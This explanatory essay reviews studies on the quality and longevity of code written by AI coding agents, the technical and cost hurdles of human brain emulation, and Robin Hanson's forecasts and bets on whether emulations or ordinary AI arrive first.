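The evidence goes against the prediction about modularity. Orlanski and colleagues gave AI coding agents 36 programming problems in stages, and at each stage the agent had to extend its own earlier code. In 77 percent of runs, complexity became more concentrated in already complicated functions. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The model wrote nearly identical branches for seven options and never moved the shared work into a separate function. *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (2026) also finds that projects written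 entirely by AI often have a step-by-step style, and recommends that people decide how to divide up a program.

Better models may not fix this. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites research in which more capable models tended to write more bloated code, with more connections between its parts. Orlanski and colleagues found mixed results. GPT-5.5 solved the most stages and its code had the least concentrated complexity of the 15 models, but complexity was slightly more concentrated in Opus 4.7's code than in Opus 4.5's. All of these models date from spring 2026 or earlier.

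*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) also supports the prediction that such code would be badly organised. It compares pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from agents and from people. For each pull request, the researchers found the new function that most resembled existing code in the program. The average similarity was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, which suggests that agents more often rewrote code they could have reused. The researchers measured this in only one project.

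*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found more duplication in human code than in AI-generated code, mainly across files. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two may be compatible. Huang and colleagues suggest that people tend to copy and paste, while language models rewrite the same logic in different words, which ordinary duplicate-detection tools miss.

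Results also depend on whether researchers examine the code in detail or its larger structure. According to Larsen and Moghaddam, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examined 806 projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor and found that code complexity rose 41 percent and warnings from automatic checks rose 30 percent. Larsen and Moghaddam themselves studied the larger structure of 151 Java projects, about half of which had adopted AI agents. Adoption increased code volume by 12.8 percent, but the number of structural flaws hardly changed. They followed each project for only about six months after adoption, so they could have missed flaws that build up slowly.

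Agents also tidy some code. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found that 26.1 percent of agents' changes to Java projects explicitly aimed to reorganise code, although the improvements were small.

It is harder to say whether AI-written code decays faster, because the result depends on the setting. In Orlanski and colleagues' tests of AI agents, the concentration of complexity in the code grew about five times as much per stage as it did between sampled versions of human projects. The ratio is rough because adding a whole feature in one stage is not equivalent to moving between two versions of a mature project. Telling the agents to avoid bloated code improved their initial code but generally did not slow its decline.

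In real projects the difference is much smaller. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked code in 182 open-source projects for a year. Later changes replaced or removed agents' and people's lines at about the same rate, but the rate of corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, was 49 percent higher for agents' lines. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of agents' lines and 2.7 percent of people's.

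In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) studied 215 projects and found that agents' code did not change sooner than human code. Agents' code lasted longer when they counted every pull request equally. In a follow-up, they repeated the analysis in 88 ways. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, still tended to last longer than human code, but the result for Devin, a more autonomous agent, depended on the method. They also found that Xia and Miller's result on corrective changes depends on how researchers classify the purpose of each change.

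The survival of a line of code is a poor measure of decay, since a line may last because it is sound or because nobody dares to change it. A better measure would be how hard people find the code to change later. *Echoes of AI* (2025) comes closest to measuring this. It studied developers making later changes by hand to code that others had written with or without AI assistants, and found that earlier AI use neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt. But the AI assistants were much weaker than today's, and one round of changes is not enough to show slow decay.

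*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest record from inside a company, covering the work of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper's main estimate is that developers' own use of AI made them about 1.5 times as productive on this measure. The rest of the increase reached all developers at the same time, and the data cannot show how much of it came from AI.

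The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which counts against the idea that the company was quickly producing code that didn't work. However, engineers reverse changes that cause obvious trouble, usually soon after making them, whereas a decaying program can work perfectly for years while becoming harder to alter. He and colleagues say that their measures miss maintainability. Human review also declined, with the share of pull requests on which a person wrote comments falling from about 39 to 21 percent.

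Where AI code is bloated, the cause may be simpler than the one Hanson proposed. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) points to training methods that reward longer answers, though nobody has shown directly that these methods make code longer. If they are the main cause, developers could change the rewards, and the bloat would be weak evidence about whether machines can write durable code.

### Using AI to replace legacy software

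AI could weaken the hold of old software by making it easier to change or cheaper to replace. So far, the evidence that AI makes it easier to change is modest. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44 percent in codebases started since 2022. In older codebases, the estimated increase was 12 percent and not statistically significant. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

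Replacement may be more promising. In October 2026, 404 Media and TechSpot reported that people were using AI to reconstruct commercial video games from the finished programs and to write working imitations of well-known office software. Such rewriting used to take a lot of human labour.

An existing program makes the job much easier because an agent can use it to get precise, immediate feedback on whether the copy is right. The agent can give both programs the same input, compare their outputs, correct any difference and repeat this thousands of times without asking anyone. In Orlanski and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, agents worked from written requirements and never saw the tests they had to pass. The best model met every requirement at only 14.8 percent of the stages, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

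A bank could use the same method to convert an old program that calculates interest. It would run several years of past transactions through both versions and compare the results to the cent. This would work less well for rare cases that don't appear in the records, such as an unusual tax rule that applies once in a decade. A program that sends instructions to other systems would also be harder to test, because the bank can't send real payments twice.

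Checking against the original also shows only that the copy behaves the same way. If an agent translates the old program piece by piece into a modern language, the new code may keep the same tangled organisation. Often the bank wants a replacement because it needs something the old program can't do, and the new features have no original to compare with.

Still, decay would matter less if replacing software were cheap. If AI cut the price of the shop's new program from $500,000 to $100,000, the shop would do best to replace it every three years, at an average cost of $155,000 a year instead of $249,000. Even if AI-written code decayed twice as fast, with the cost of changes growing 40 percent a year, replacing it every two years would cost $170,000 a year. Artificial code could then compete for the stable, long-lasting tasks that Hanson thought it would lose because it decays quickly.

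The saving depends on how much it costs to check each new version. At the company whose output doubled, the number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, and automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. Where a new program's output can be compared with the old one's, checking could become almost as cheap as writing the code. Elsewhere, a firm still needs people who understand what the software is supposed to do, and their time may soon cost more than writing the code.

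## What it takes to emulate a human brain

To emulate a brain, researchers would need a detailed scan of it, a model of each type of cell and enough cheap computing power. Neuroscientists and chip makers are working on these separately, and which of the three is ready last will largely determine how suddenly emulations enter the labour market.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model an emulation only if it produces the brain's behaviour through the same internal causes. A model that only matches the behaviour is a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the diarist's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

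### Scanning the wiring

Researchers can currently map a brain's wiring finely enough only after death. They preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. A nerve fibre one millimetre long can pass through 50,000 images, so even a very low error rate can leave the traced neuron cut in two or joined to its neighbour.

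The first complete map, in 1986, covered the roughly 300 neurons of a worm, *C. elegans*. Researchers traced them by hand with coloured pens, and the project took 15 years. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of the 139,255 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain and about 50 million synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to each other. Thanks to better software, proofreading took only about 19 minutes per neuron, or 33 person-years in total.

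Zanichelli and colleagues also describe a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which another team released in 2025. The map covers about 166,000 neurons, including those in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of how a fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that this newer map challenges the idea that the fly controls its behaviour centrally. If so, a scan of the brain alone would miss part of what controls the fly's behaviour.

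Maps of mammal brains still cover only small pieces. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the whole. It contains nearly as many neurons as a fly's brain, but ten times as many synapses. The largest densely mapped piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. When researchers released that map, they had proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

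| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 50 million | about 250 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | 500 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Image data | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes |
| Time on one microscope | 2.3 days | 79 years | 190,000 years |
| Cost of microscope time | $56,000 to $280,000 | $0.7 to $3.5 billion | $1.7 to $8.3 trillion |

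Most of these figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The mouse's synapse count assumes that its whole brain is as dense as the mapped piece. The last two rows assume one of today's fastest electron microscopes, running nonstop at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. It images about 200 million points a second, spaced 10 nanometres apart.

Microscopes can work in parallel. Twenty could image a mouse brain in four years, but imaging a human brain in a decade would take 19,000, and only a handful of places in the world have several. Images of a human brain would fill at least an eighth of the world's estimated 2025 data storage, although compression can shrink them about 128-fold.

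Proofreading the map of one large neuron from a mouse's cortex takes about 40 hours and costs about $400, and a whole mouse brain could cost more than $1 billion. Ordinary AI is already reducing this cost. Januszewski and colleagues reported in 2025 that their PATHFINDER system let proofreaders work 84 times as fast on high-quality images. The full cost of mapping a neuron, including scanning, fell from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

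Cheaper microscopes might help more. In expansion microscopy, researchers embed brain tissue in a gel that swells in water, enlarging the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show its synapses. One team used a standard microscope to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain this way in six and a half hours. That is about a twelfth of the speed of the fastest electron microscopes, but those cost millions. The method can also show which proteins are at each synapse, which electron microscopes mostly miss.

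### From wiring to working cells

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how that effect changes over time. The map for the worm C. elegans is 40 years old and covers only 300 neurons, yet nobody has built a faithful emulation of the worm. When researchers stimulated neurons in its head and measured the response across 23,433 pairs, the signals often didn't follow the wiring, because some travel as chemicals outside the synapses.

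Emulation has worked better for the fly, at least for simple reflexes. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working model of about 127,400 neurons. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the chemical that the sending neuron probably releases determines whether the signal excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

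The team adjusted only one number, which scales the strength of every synapse. They set it so that when they strongly stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons, a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. They then switched other model neurons on or off and compared the results with experiments on living flies.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model got 91 percent of 164 predictions right. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* gives 95 percent and describes it as accuracy in predicting motor behaviour. The 164 predictions mainly concern feeding and grooming, two circuits that biologists already knew well, so neither figure means that the model does over 90 percent of what a fly does. The model's neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them, and its connections never change, so it cannot learn.

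In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had announced a complete emulated fly brain that produces several behaviours. In Eon's video, the virtual fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes more modest claims. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts what the virtual body touches or tastes into activity in the matching sensory neurons, updates the brain model, and reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. Separate programs, trained to imitate walking flies, then compute the leg movements. Eon's staff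 chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the movement.

The brain model influences when Eon's fly turns, grooms or eats, but does not produce the walking itself. Visual signals reach the model but hardly affect what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. Eon's fly is still a simulation by the minimum standard for emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues propose, which requires connections that can grow and disappear and several interacting chemical signalling systems. Shiu worked on both the 2024 model and Eon's fly. He also co-authored the 2025 report, which discloses his stake in Eon.

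An emulation that couldn't learn might keep the skills of the person it was copied from, but it would be a poor employee because it would forget each instruction soon after hearing it. For most jobs, a useful cell model therefore has to include the slow changes in synapses that store new memories. Researchers still cannot reliably track those changes in living brains.

In a worm or a young fish, researchers can record the activity of a large share of the neurons and adjust a model until it matches the recordings. In a mouse, they can record only about a million of the 70 million neurons at once, mostly near the surface because brain tissue scatters light. For a mouse or a person, they will have to infer how most neurons behave from their appearance in a scan.

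There is some evidence that researchers can infer function from a brain's structure. In mouse cortex, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to learn many more such rules in small animals, where they can measure both structure and activity, and then apply them to larger brains. This may take a lot of rules, because a model can match a recording of overall activity even when the settings of its cells are wrong.

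Other mouse models predict brain activity without reproducing the brain's wiring. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network could then predict how the neurons would respond to new films. Stanford's Digital Brain Project also aims to predict brain activity rather than copy a brain. Such models could make many experiments unnecessary, but predicting how a mouse's visual cortex responds to a film is far from capturing what that mouse has learned in its life.

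### Computing power and the cost of an hour

How much computing an em needs depends on how much biological detail its cell models must include. The standard list of options comes from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives the roadmap's estimates for three of them, in arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s):

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | FLOP/s for a human brain |
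|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | Which neurons fire, and how strong the synapses are | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Also the voltages and currents within each cell | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of chemicals in each part of a cell | 10^25 |

Each step up the list multiplies the bill at least a thousandfold. Across all its levels, the roadmap's estimates run from 10^15 to 10^30.

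In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) instead asked how much computing would be enough to do the tasks a brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One is to count the brain's signals. If 100 trillion synapses each pass on one signal a second, and a computer needs ten operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith found estimates of this kind between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s plausible.

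Another method takes the computing power needed to imitate a part of the brain that software can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Carlsmith gave the scaled-up estimates less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical of the brain. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks, and put the chance that they require more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent.

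These figures apply only if someone has the right software, which Carlsmith warns may be very hard to create. They also allow for software that does a task differently from the brain. An em has to copy the brain's method, because its skills are stored in the details of one person's cells. If those details include the chemistry inside each cell, an em could need 10^25 FLOP/s to do a job that well-designed AI could do with 10^15.

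Suppose a chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, about the speed of one Nvidia H100, rents for $3 an hour. An em that needed 10^15 FLOP/s would then cost about $3 an hour to run, a tenth of the pay of someone who earns $30 an hour. At 10^18 FLOP/s it would cost $3,000 an hour, or 100 times that person's wage. Carlsmith's 2020 figures imply a similar price for computing. A chip that ran at 10^14 FLOP/s cost about $10,000 then, so ten of them used for five years would cost $2.28 an hour, before electricity.

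Memory could make the price much higher. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory and up to 4 million operations a second. If human neurons needed the same, fewer than 350 of the $3-an-hour chips could do the arithmetic for a human brain. But the brain would also need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes of memory, which would fill 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest-memory chips they list. Even at $3 an hour each, those chips would cost $13,500 to $27,000 an hour in total, and they would be idle most of the time, waiting for data.

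The largest trial so far was even more expensive. Lu and colleagues ran a model with 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 chips, at least 65 times slower than a real brain. At that speed, an em would take about three weeks to complete an eight-hour working day. One hour of its experience would use 910,000 chip-hours, which would cost $91,000 even at ten cents each. The model also had fewer synapses than a real brain, and its connections followed statistical patterns from brain imaging rather than any one person's wiring.

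Better software could reduce the computing power needed. Most brain models update every synapse thousands of times a second, although a typical neuron fires only a few times a second. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives could cut the arithmetic by a factor of a hundred or more, but would barely reduce the memory required.

### Which requirement comes last

Suppose researchers have a good scan and good cell models before computing is cheap, and the first em costs $3,000 an hour to run. Almost nobody earns that much, so employers would use ems only for a few exceptionally valuable jobs. If the price of computing halved every two years, an em would take about 13 years to become as cheap as a worker on $30 an hour. Ems would move into the best-paid desk jobs first, then into lower-paid ones, and people in other jobs would have years of warning.

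If scanning comes last and an em costs $3 an hour by then, ems made from the first good scan would immediately undercut most office workers. A computing centre with 100,000 H100 chips, which xAI had built by 2024, could run 100,000 copies if memory were no obstacle. All the copies could come from one scan, so a very expensive scan would delay the first em but do little to slow the spread of later ones. Shared among ten million copies, the $1.7 trillion scan in the table would cost $170,000 per copy.

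The outcome would be similar if cell models came last, but there might be less warning. A project to scan a human brain would be hard to miss because it would need thousands of microscopes and years of work. But a small team could discover a missing rule about how synapses change, and anyone with a stored scan and enough chips could then try it. The team would probably test the rule on animals first, though. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a successful mouse emulation to bring massive investment in human emulation, so a mouse emulation might provide some warning.

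Even if ems were cheap, training them and fitting them into firms' work would take time, but less time than a hundredfold fall in the price of computing.

The requirements also depend on one another. Researchers who don't know which details matter can include all of them if they can measure them and have enough computing power. The first em might therefore run on a very detailed and expensive model. Once it worked, its makers could remove details one at a time and see whether its behaviour changed. If they found that a model needing 10^22 FLOP/s worked just as well at 10^18, the computing cost of running an em would fall 10,000-fold without any improvement in chips. Ems could then spread quickly even if computing power had been the last requirement to be met.

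If simple spiking neurons are enough, computing looks closer to ready than scanning or cell modelling. The largest AI computing centres already exceed 10^18 FLOP/s, while scanning a human brain would take 190,000 years of microscope time and nobody has a cell model that learns as a brain does. This would suggest that ems will arrive suddenly. But if an em needs the voltages inside every cell, running it would cost about $30 million an hour at today's assumed price. Even if that price halved every two years, it would take 40 years to fall to $30, so computing could easily be the last of the three to be ready. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and these researchers can find out how much detail an em needs only by building models of small brains and testing them.

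## Whether emulations or ordinary AI arrive first

Suppose ems become cheap while people still earn half of the world's income. Most office workers would soon compete with ems that have human skills and cost a fraction as much, and much of the workers' pay could pass to the owners of ems within a few years. If ordinary AI arrives first, and people earn only a tenth of the world's income when ems appear, there would be much less human work left for ems to take. Ems might replace programs in some jobs, but that would mainly hurt the programs' owners.

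The order could also affect how much of today's society survives. In his 2016 essay, Hanson argues that ems would be similar enough to people to fit into existing professions, firms and cities. Ordinary machines might work best in very different arrangements, perhaps ones like today's large software systems. If ems came first, the machines that later replaced them would have to fit into an economy that grew out of the human one, so more of today's society would last.

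Hanson expected emulations to come first. He thought that computing, scanning and cell models would probably all be good enough within roughly a century, and that ordinary AI would need two to four centuries to do almost all jobs. He shows no calculation for the first estimate, and the second comes from his own informal survey.

### Asking researchers how far they had come

In his 2012 blog post *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson recalls wondering, during talks at a conference on probability in AI, how far the field had come in twenty years. The best demonstration he saw was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges found 26.7 percent of its sentences true, and only 7.9 percent described something important in the video. Hanson thought this impressive for such a hard problem.

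He guessed that progress in the areas he knew best had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability in those twenty years, and had not noticeably sped up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he put the same question to experts he met at talks, workshops and private events. He wanted them to judge each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out an area that happened to go well.

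A field that covers 5 percent of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years would need 400 years to cover all of it at that pace, and one that covers 10 percent would need 200. Hanson trusted this calculation more than direct forecasts. For more than five decades, AI researchers who volunteered a public prediction had put human-level AI about thirty years away, and the earliest of those predictions had already failed. He thought veterans would know far more about recent progress in their own specialty than about the distant future of the whole field.

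AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers. The selection below also shows how much longer each field would need at the same rate.

| Researcher and year | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Years left at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Representing knowledge | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
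| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years before | 0 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 180 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Hanson's sample consisted of only about 15 people he happened to meet. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cited "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of a sample not chosen by objective criteria.

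A larger survey implied a much shorter wait. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) compares the answers Hanson collected with those of 107 machine-learning researchers who answered a similar question in 2016. Assuming steady progress, the median wait from 2020 was 372 years for Hanson's respondents and 36 years for the larger group. Differences in experience explain some of the gap. Eight people in the larger survey had worked in their field for at least 20 years, as Hanson's respondents had, and their median was 142 years, compared with 24 years for those with less than ten years' experience. The larger survey also left out slow-moving fields outside machine learning, such as knowledge representation.

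Veterans may give longer estimates because they have better judgment, but they would also do so if most of the progress was recent. Suppose a field covers 5 percent of the distance in one decade and 15 percent in the next. Someone who saw both decades reports 20 percent in 20 years, which implies 80 more years. A newcomer who saw only the second decade saw the field cover 15 of the remaining 95 percentage points, which implies about 53 more years. The newcomer's estimate is better if the recent pace continues.

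It is also hard to say what "5 percent of the way" means, because researchers have no unit for the distance between a program that recognises a few objects and one that sees as well as a person. Two experts who agree about everything the field has achieved could still give answers that differ tenfold because they disagree about how much remains, and the calculation would then give timelines that differ by centuries.

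The assumption of a steady rate matters most. Suppose a field's speed doubles every ten years, and it has covered 5 percent of the distance in its first twenty. It covered less than two percentage points in the first decade and a little over three in the second, and a respondent might easily miss that difference. At a steady rate the field needs 380 more years, but if its speed keeps doubling it needs about 39.

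By the end of 2014 only one respondent, Dollar, had reported that progress was accelerating. Three more reported acceleration in 2015 and 2016, and all three placed it within the previous five years, when deep learning (the training of large neural networks) was spreading through the field. In AI Impacts' final count, four people thought progress was speeding up, three thought it was steady, two thought it was slowing down, and six gave no answer. Yet in December 2016 Hanson wrote that experts had typically seen no noticeable acceleration. The blog Bayesian Investor objected that he played down the lack of consensus among the experts he relied on.

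Hanson's estimate of a century for emulations must assume that the technologies they need will improve much faster than they have so far. Forty years after the first complete wiring map of a worm's nervous system, researchers have densely mapped less than a millionth of a human brain. At that rate, the rest would take more than 40 million years. Nobody expects it to take that long, because scanning keeps getting faster and cheaper, but computing and AI research were also growing quickly when Hanson did his survey.

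### Many small advances

Even if the average wait for AI is long, AI could arrive soon if it depends on a single discovery. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson considers an average wait of two centuries. If AI depends on one breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance that it comes next year is about 1 in 200. If AI instead requires a great many small advances, the early and late ones mostly offset each other, and AI will arrive in two centuries, give or take perhaps 10 percent.

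Hanson thinks innovation usually comes in many small steps. He points out that the most-cited research papers receive only a small share of all citations, and that this pattern is about the same in every academic field. The best available locomotives have also improved mostly in small steps since about 1800. He accepts that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat champions at the board game Go, was a larger step than smooth progress would have produced, but he thinks computing had seen comparable steps throughout the previous seventy years. Big ideas also tend to need many smaller ones before they work, which spreads their effects over time.

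The argument gave Hanson a reason to think that ems would find plenty of work. In his 2019 post on Overcoming Bias, he called it "pretty crazy", though not impossible, to expect one team to find a few key insights and quickly build a system better than people at almost everything. Without such a discovery, ordinary AI would take over tasks gradually and leave many for ems whenever they came. In *The Age of Em*, he had given the book at least a 5 percent chance of usefully describing the future. In the post, he raised that to 80 percent and offered to bet on it at even odds.

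Hanson's 80 percent applies to a claim about what happens once ems become as cheap as the median human worker, not to whether ems come first. He offered to bet that within some number of doublings of the economy after that point, more than some share of world income would go to em work, and that the book would be a useful guide to that period. He specified neither the number of doublings nor the share, and thought the book would still be relevant if ems earned only 10 percent of world income. He could therefore be right even if ems arrived long after ordinary AI had taken most human jobs.

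One objection is that a general ability could set off rapid progress in many fields. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) observed that very lumpy advances are rare, and so are technologies that broadly improve abilities. A reader replied that the two are probably correlated, since an AI that could improve itself might produce a sudden advance. If so, they are more likely to occur together than their separate rarity suggests. METR found that AI already seems to be speeding up its own development at Anthropic, though so far mostly on well-specified tasks.

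A simpler reply is that innovations can be as small as Hanson has observed and still come very quickly when many well-funded teams work on them. Their size also does not indicate how many remain. Language models improved in roughly this way, through larger training runs, better data and many changes to training methods. The time horizons METR measured rose along a fairly regular curve, without one great discovery. Hanson may have been right that no single team would suddenly invent human-level AI, but his estimate of when it would come may still have been far too late.

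His survey also treats each subfield as if it had to reach human level separately. Developers have since made rapid progress in translation, programming, image recognition and question answering with one general method, training large neural networks. Averaging past progress in separate subfields could not have predicted this.

### Forecasts against results

The estimates in Hanson's survey look worst for language. At the rate Cardie gave in 2013, natural language processing would reach human level in 2093. Kautz's answer implies 2196, though he had noticed progress speeding up. By 2026, language models could translate, summarise and answer questions about as well as people, all central tasks of the field when Hanson asked.

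Hanson also lost a bet that OpenAI's GPT series would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. The Metaculus forecasting question *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020) resolved against him. Because he judges machines by what customers pay for them, this loss counts more heavily against his view than any demonstration would. However, his bet on the labour share turned out well. Language models sold much better than he expected, but workers kept most of their share of income.

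Forecasters who looked only about a year ahead came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median predictions for 2025 with the actual results. The median prediction was nearly right on two benchmarks, but about 13 percentage points too low on simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills.

These forecasts concern test scores and revenue, and AI could do very well on both long before it does almost all jobs. The results since 2020 undermine the estimate of two to four centuries, which assumed that the slow progress of 1992 to 2012 would continue, but they don't establish when AI will do almost all jobs. For ems to come first now, ordinary AI would probably have to stall well short of doing most human work for the decades it may take to scan a human brain and model its cells.

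### Bets on the order

Matthew Barnett, who researches AI forecasting, has a bet with Hanson on whether ems will come before "de novo" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities that is not copied from a brain. Barnett put the question to forecasters on Metaculus in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and the 71 who answered gave Hanson a 3 percent chance.

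Barnett has changed his mind about how fast AI is moving. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, he and Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet to people who thought AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu followed in December.

Hanson made a similar bet with Joshua Fox, and its terms show how hard it is to define which technology comes first. They will compare the two technologies when machines with human-level general intelligence or better routinely control more computing power than ordinary people do. They measure computing power in gate operations per second, or the equivalent for human brains. If emulation-based machines then control more of that power than other intelligent machines do, Fox pays Hanson whatever $3,000 invested in funds like the S&P 500 is then worth. Otherwise Hanson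 pays Fox the same amount. The bet is void if its terms no longer make sense by then.

They later added a rule for machines that only partly resemble brains. The winner depends on whether the machines are closer to an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain or to the general algorithms typical of AI journals. Language models are much closer to such algorithms, since nobody scans a brain to make them, so Fox would win if language models or their successors dominated.

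A commenter on the forecasting question *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053* raises a further difficulty for ems, taken from the AI researcher Steve Byrnes. Because the brain evolved rather than being designed, its cells probably affect one another through many side channels as well as their obvious signals. An emulation has to get all the important interactions right, whereas someone building a new AI can take the useful principles and ignore the rest. Ems would therefore come first only if researchers finished checking every important detail before anyone used the same knowledge to build another kind of AI.

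This objection is strongest if brain research leads to human-level AI. Recent work on brain scanning has contributed little to language models, so ordinary AI may reach that level without further advances in neuroscience.

### Copying people through their writing

Hanson explained his side of the bet with Fox by comparing minds to bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes. Such systems accumulate so much useful detail that adapting an old one is usually far easier than designing a new one. The human mind is among the most intricate of these systems, and much of the economy has developed around its habits and limits. He therefore expected any new kind of mind that could inherit most of this detail at once to have a strong advantage.

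Hanson applied his argument about inheritance to emulation, but training on human writing has turned out to be another way to inherit some of the detail. To predict the next words of a contract, a repair manual or a doctor's letter, a model has to learn a good deal of what the writer knew about law, engines or medicine. It also learns how lawyers write to clients and how doctors break bad news. Developers get all this without scanning a brain or modelling its cells. Hanson's argument therefore now gives some support to ordinary AI, which he expected to have to start nearly from scratch.

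The copy is incomplete, though. A language model could learn from an insurance company's manual which documents a claim requires, and from court records why earlier claims failed. But an experienced claims adjuster also notices when a caller's story sounds rehearsed, remembers which garage pads its bills and knows which manager will approve an exception, and nobody may ever have written those things down. An em of the adjuster would have all of this knowledge. It would also have one person's memories and motives, whereas a language model learns from the writing of millions of people and can combine knowledge that no individual has.

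Companies may not need a brain scan to capture more of the adjuster's skill. They could record phone calls, screen activity and corrections to drafts, and train a model on the results. This would work less well for skills that leave few traces, such as a nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse, or for situations that come up once in a career. Current models are weak at messy work, which suggests that a lot of useful knowledge is still missing from their training.

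A language model can earn money even if it captures only part of what a worker knows. For example, it can answer routine insurance questions using only the manual. As language models take over more tasks and more recordings are made of how people work, there is less left that only a brain emulation could do.

### Hanson's later view

In Info-Tech's *Robin Hanson*, an interview from about ten years after *The Age of Em*, Hanson accepted that emulation is not obviously the first kind of AI people will get, but he still saw "a substantial chance" that ems would be the first AI at human level. He also defended the book on much more modest grounds than in 2019, arguing that if a future has even a 1 percent chance of happening, one in a hundred books about the future should be about it.

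Hanson now fears, and perhaps expects, that the em era will come later than he had hoped. The reason he gave Info-Tech is that humanity has damaged the process by which cultures evolve, not that language models have progressed. Three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures with about a thousand people each, and those with harmful customs could fail while others grew. A few very large cultures have since replaced them. Technology and business methods spread faster within these, but there are too few separate cultures for selection among them to work well. Hanson expects today's civilisation to peak and decline, and thinks it could be quite a while before its successors build ems.

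Such a decline would probably delay ordinary AI too, unless AI had taken over most work before it began. So even if Hanson is right about culture, his forecast gives little reason to expect ems to come first.

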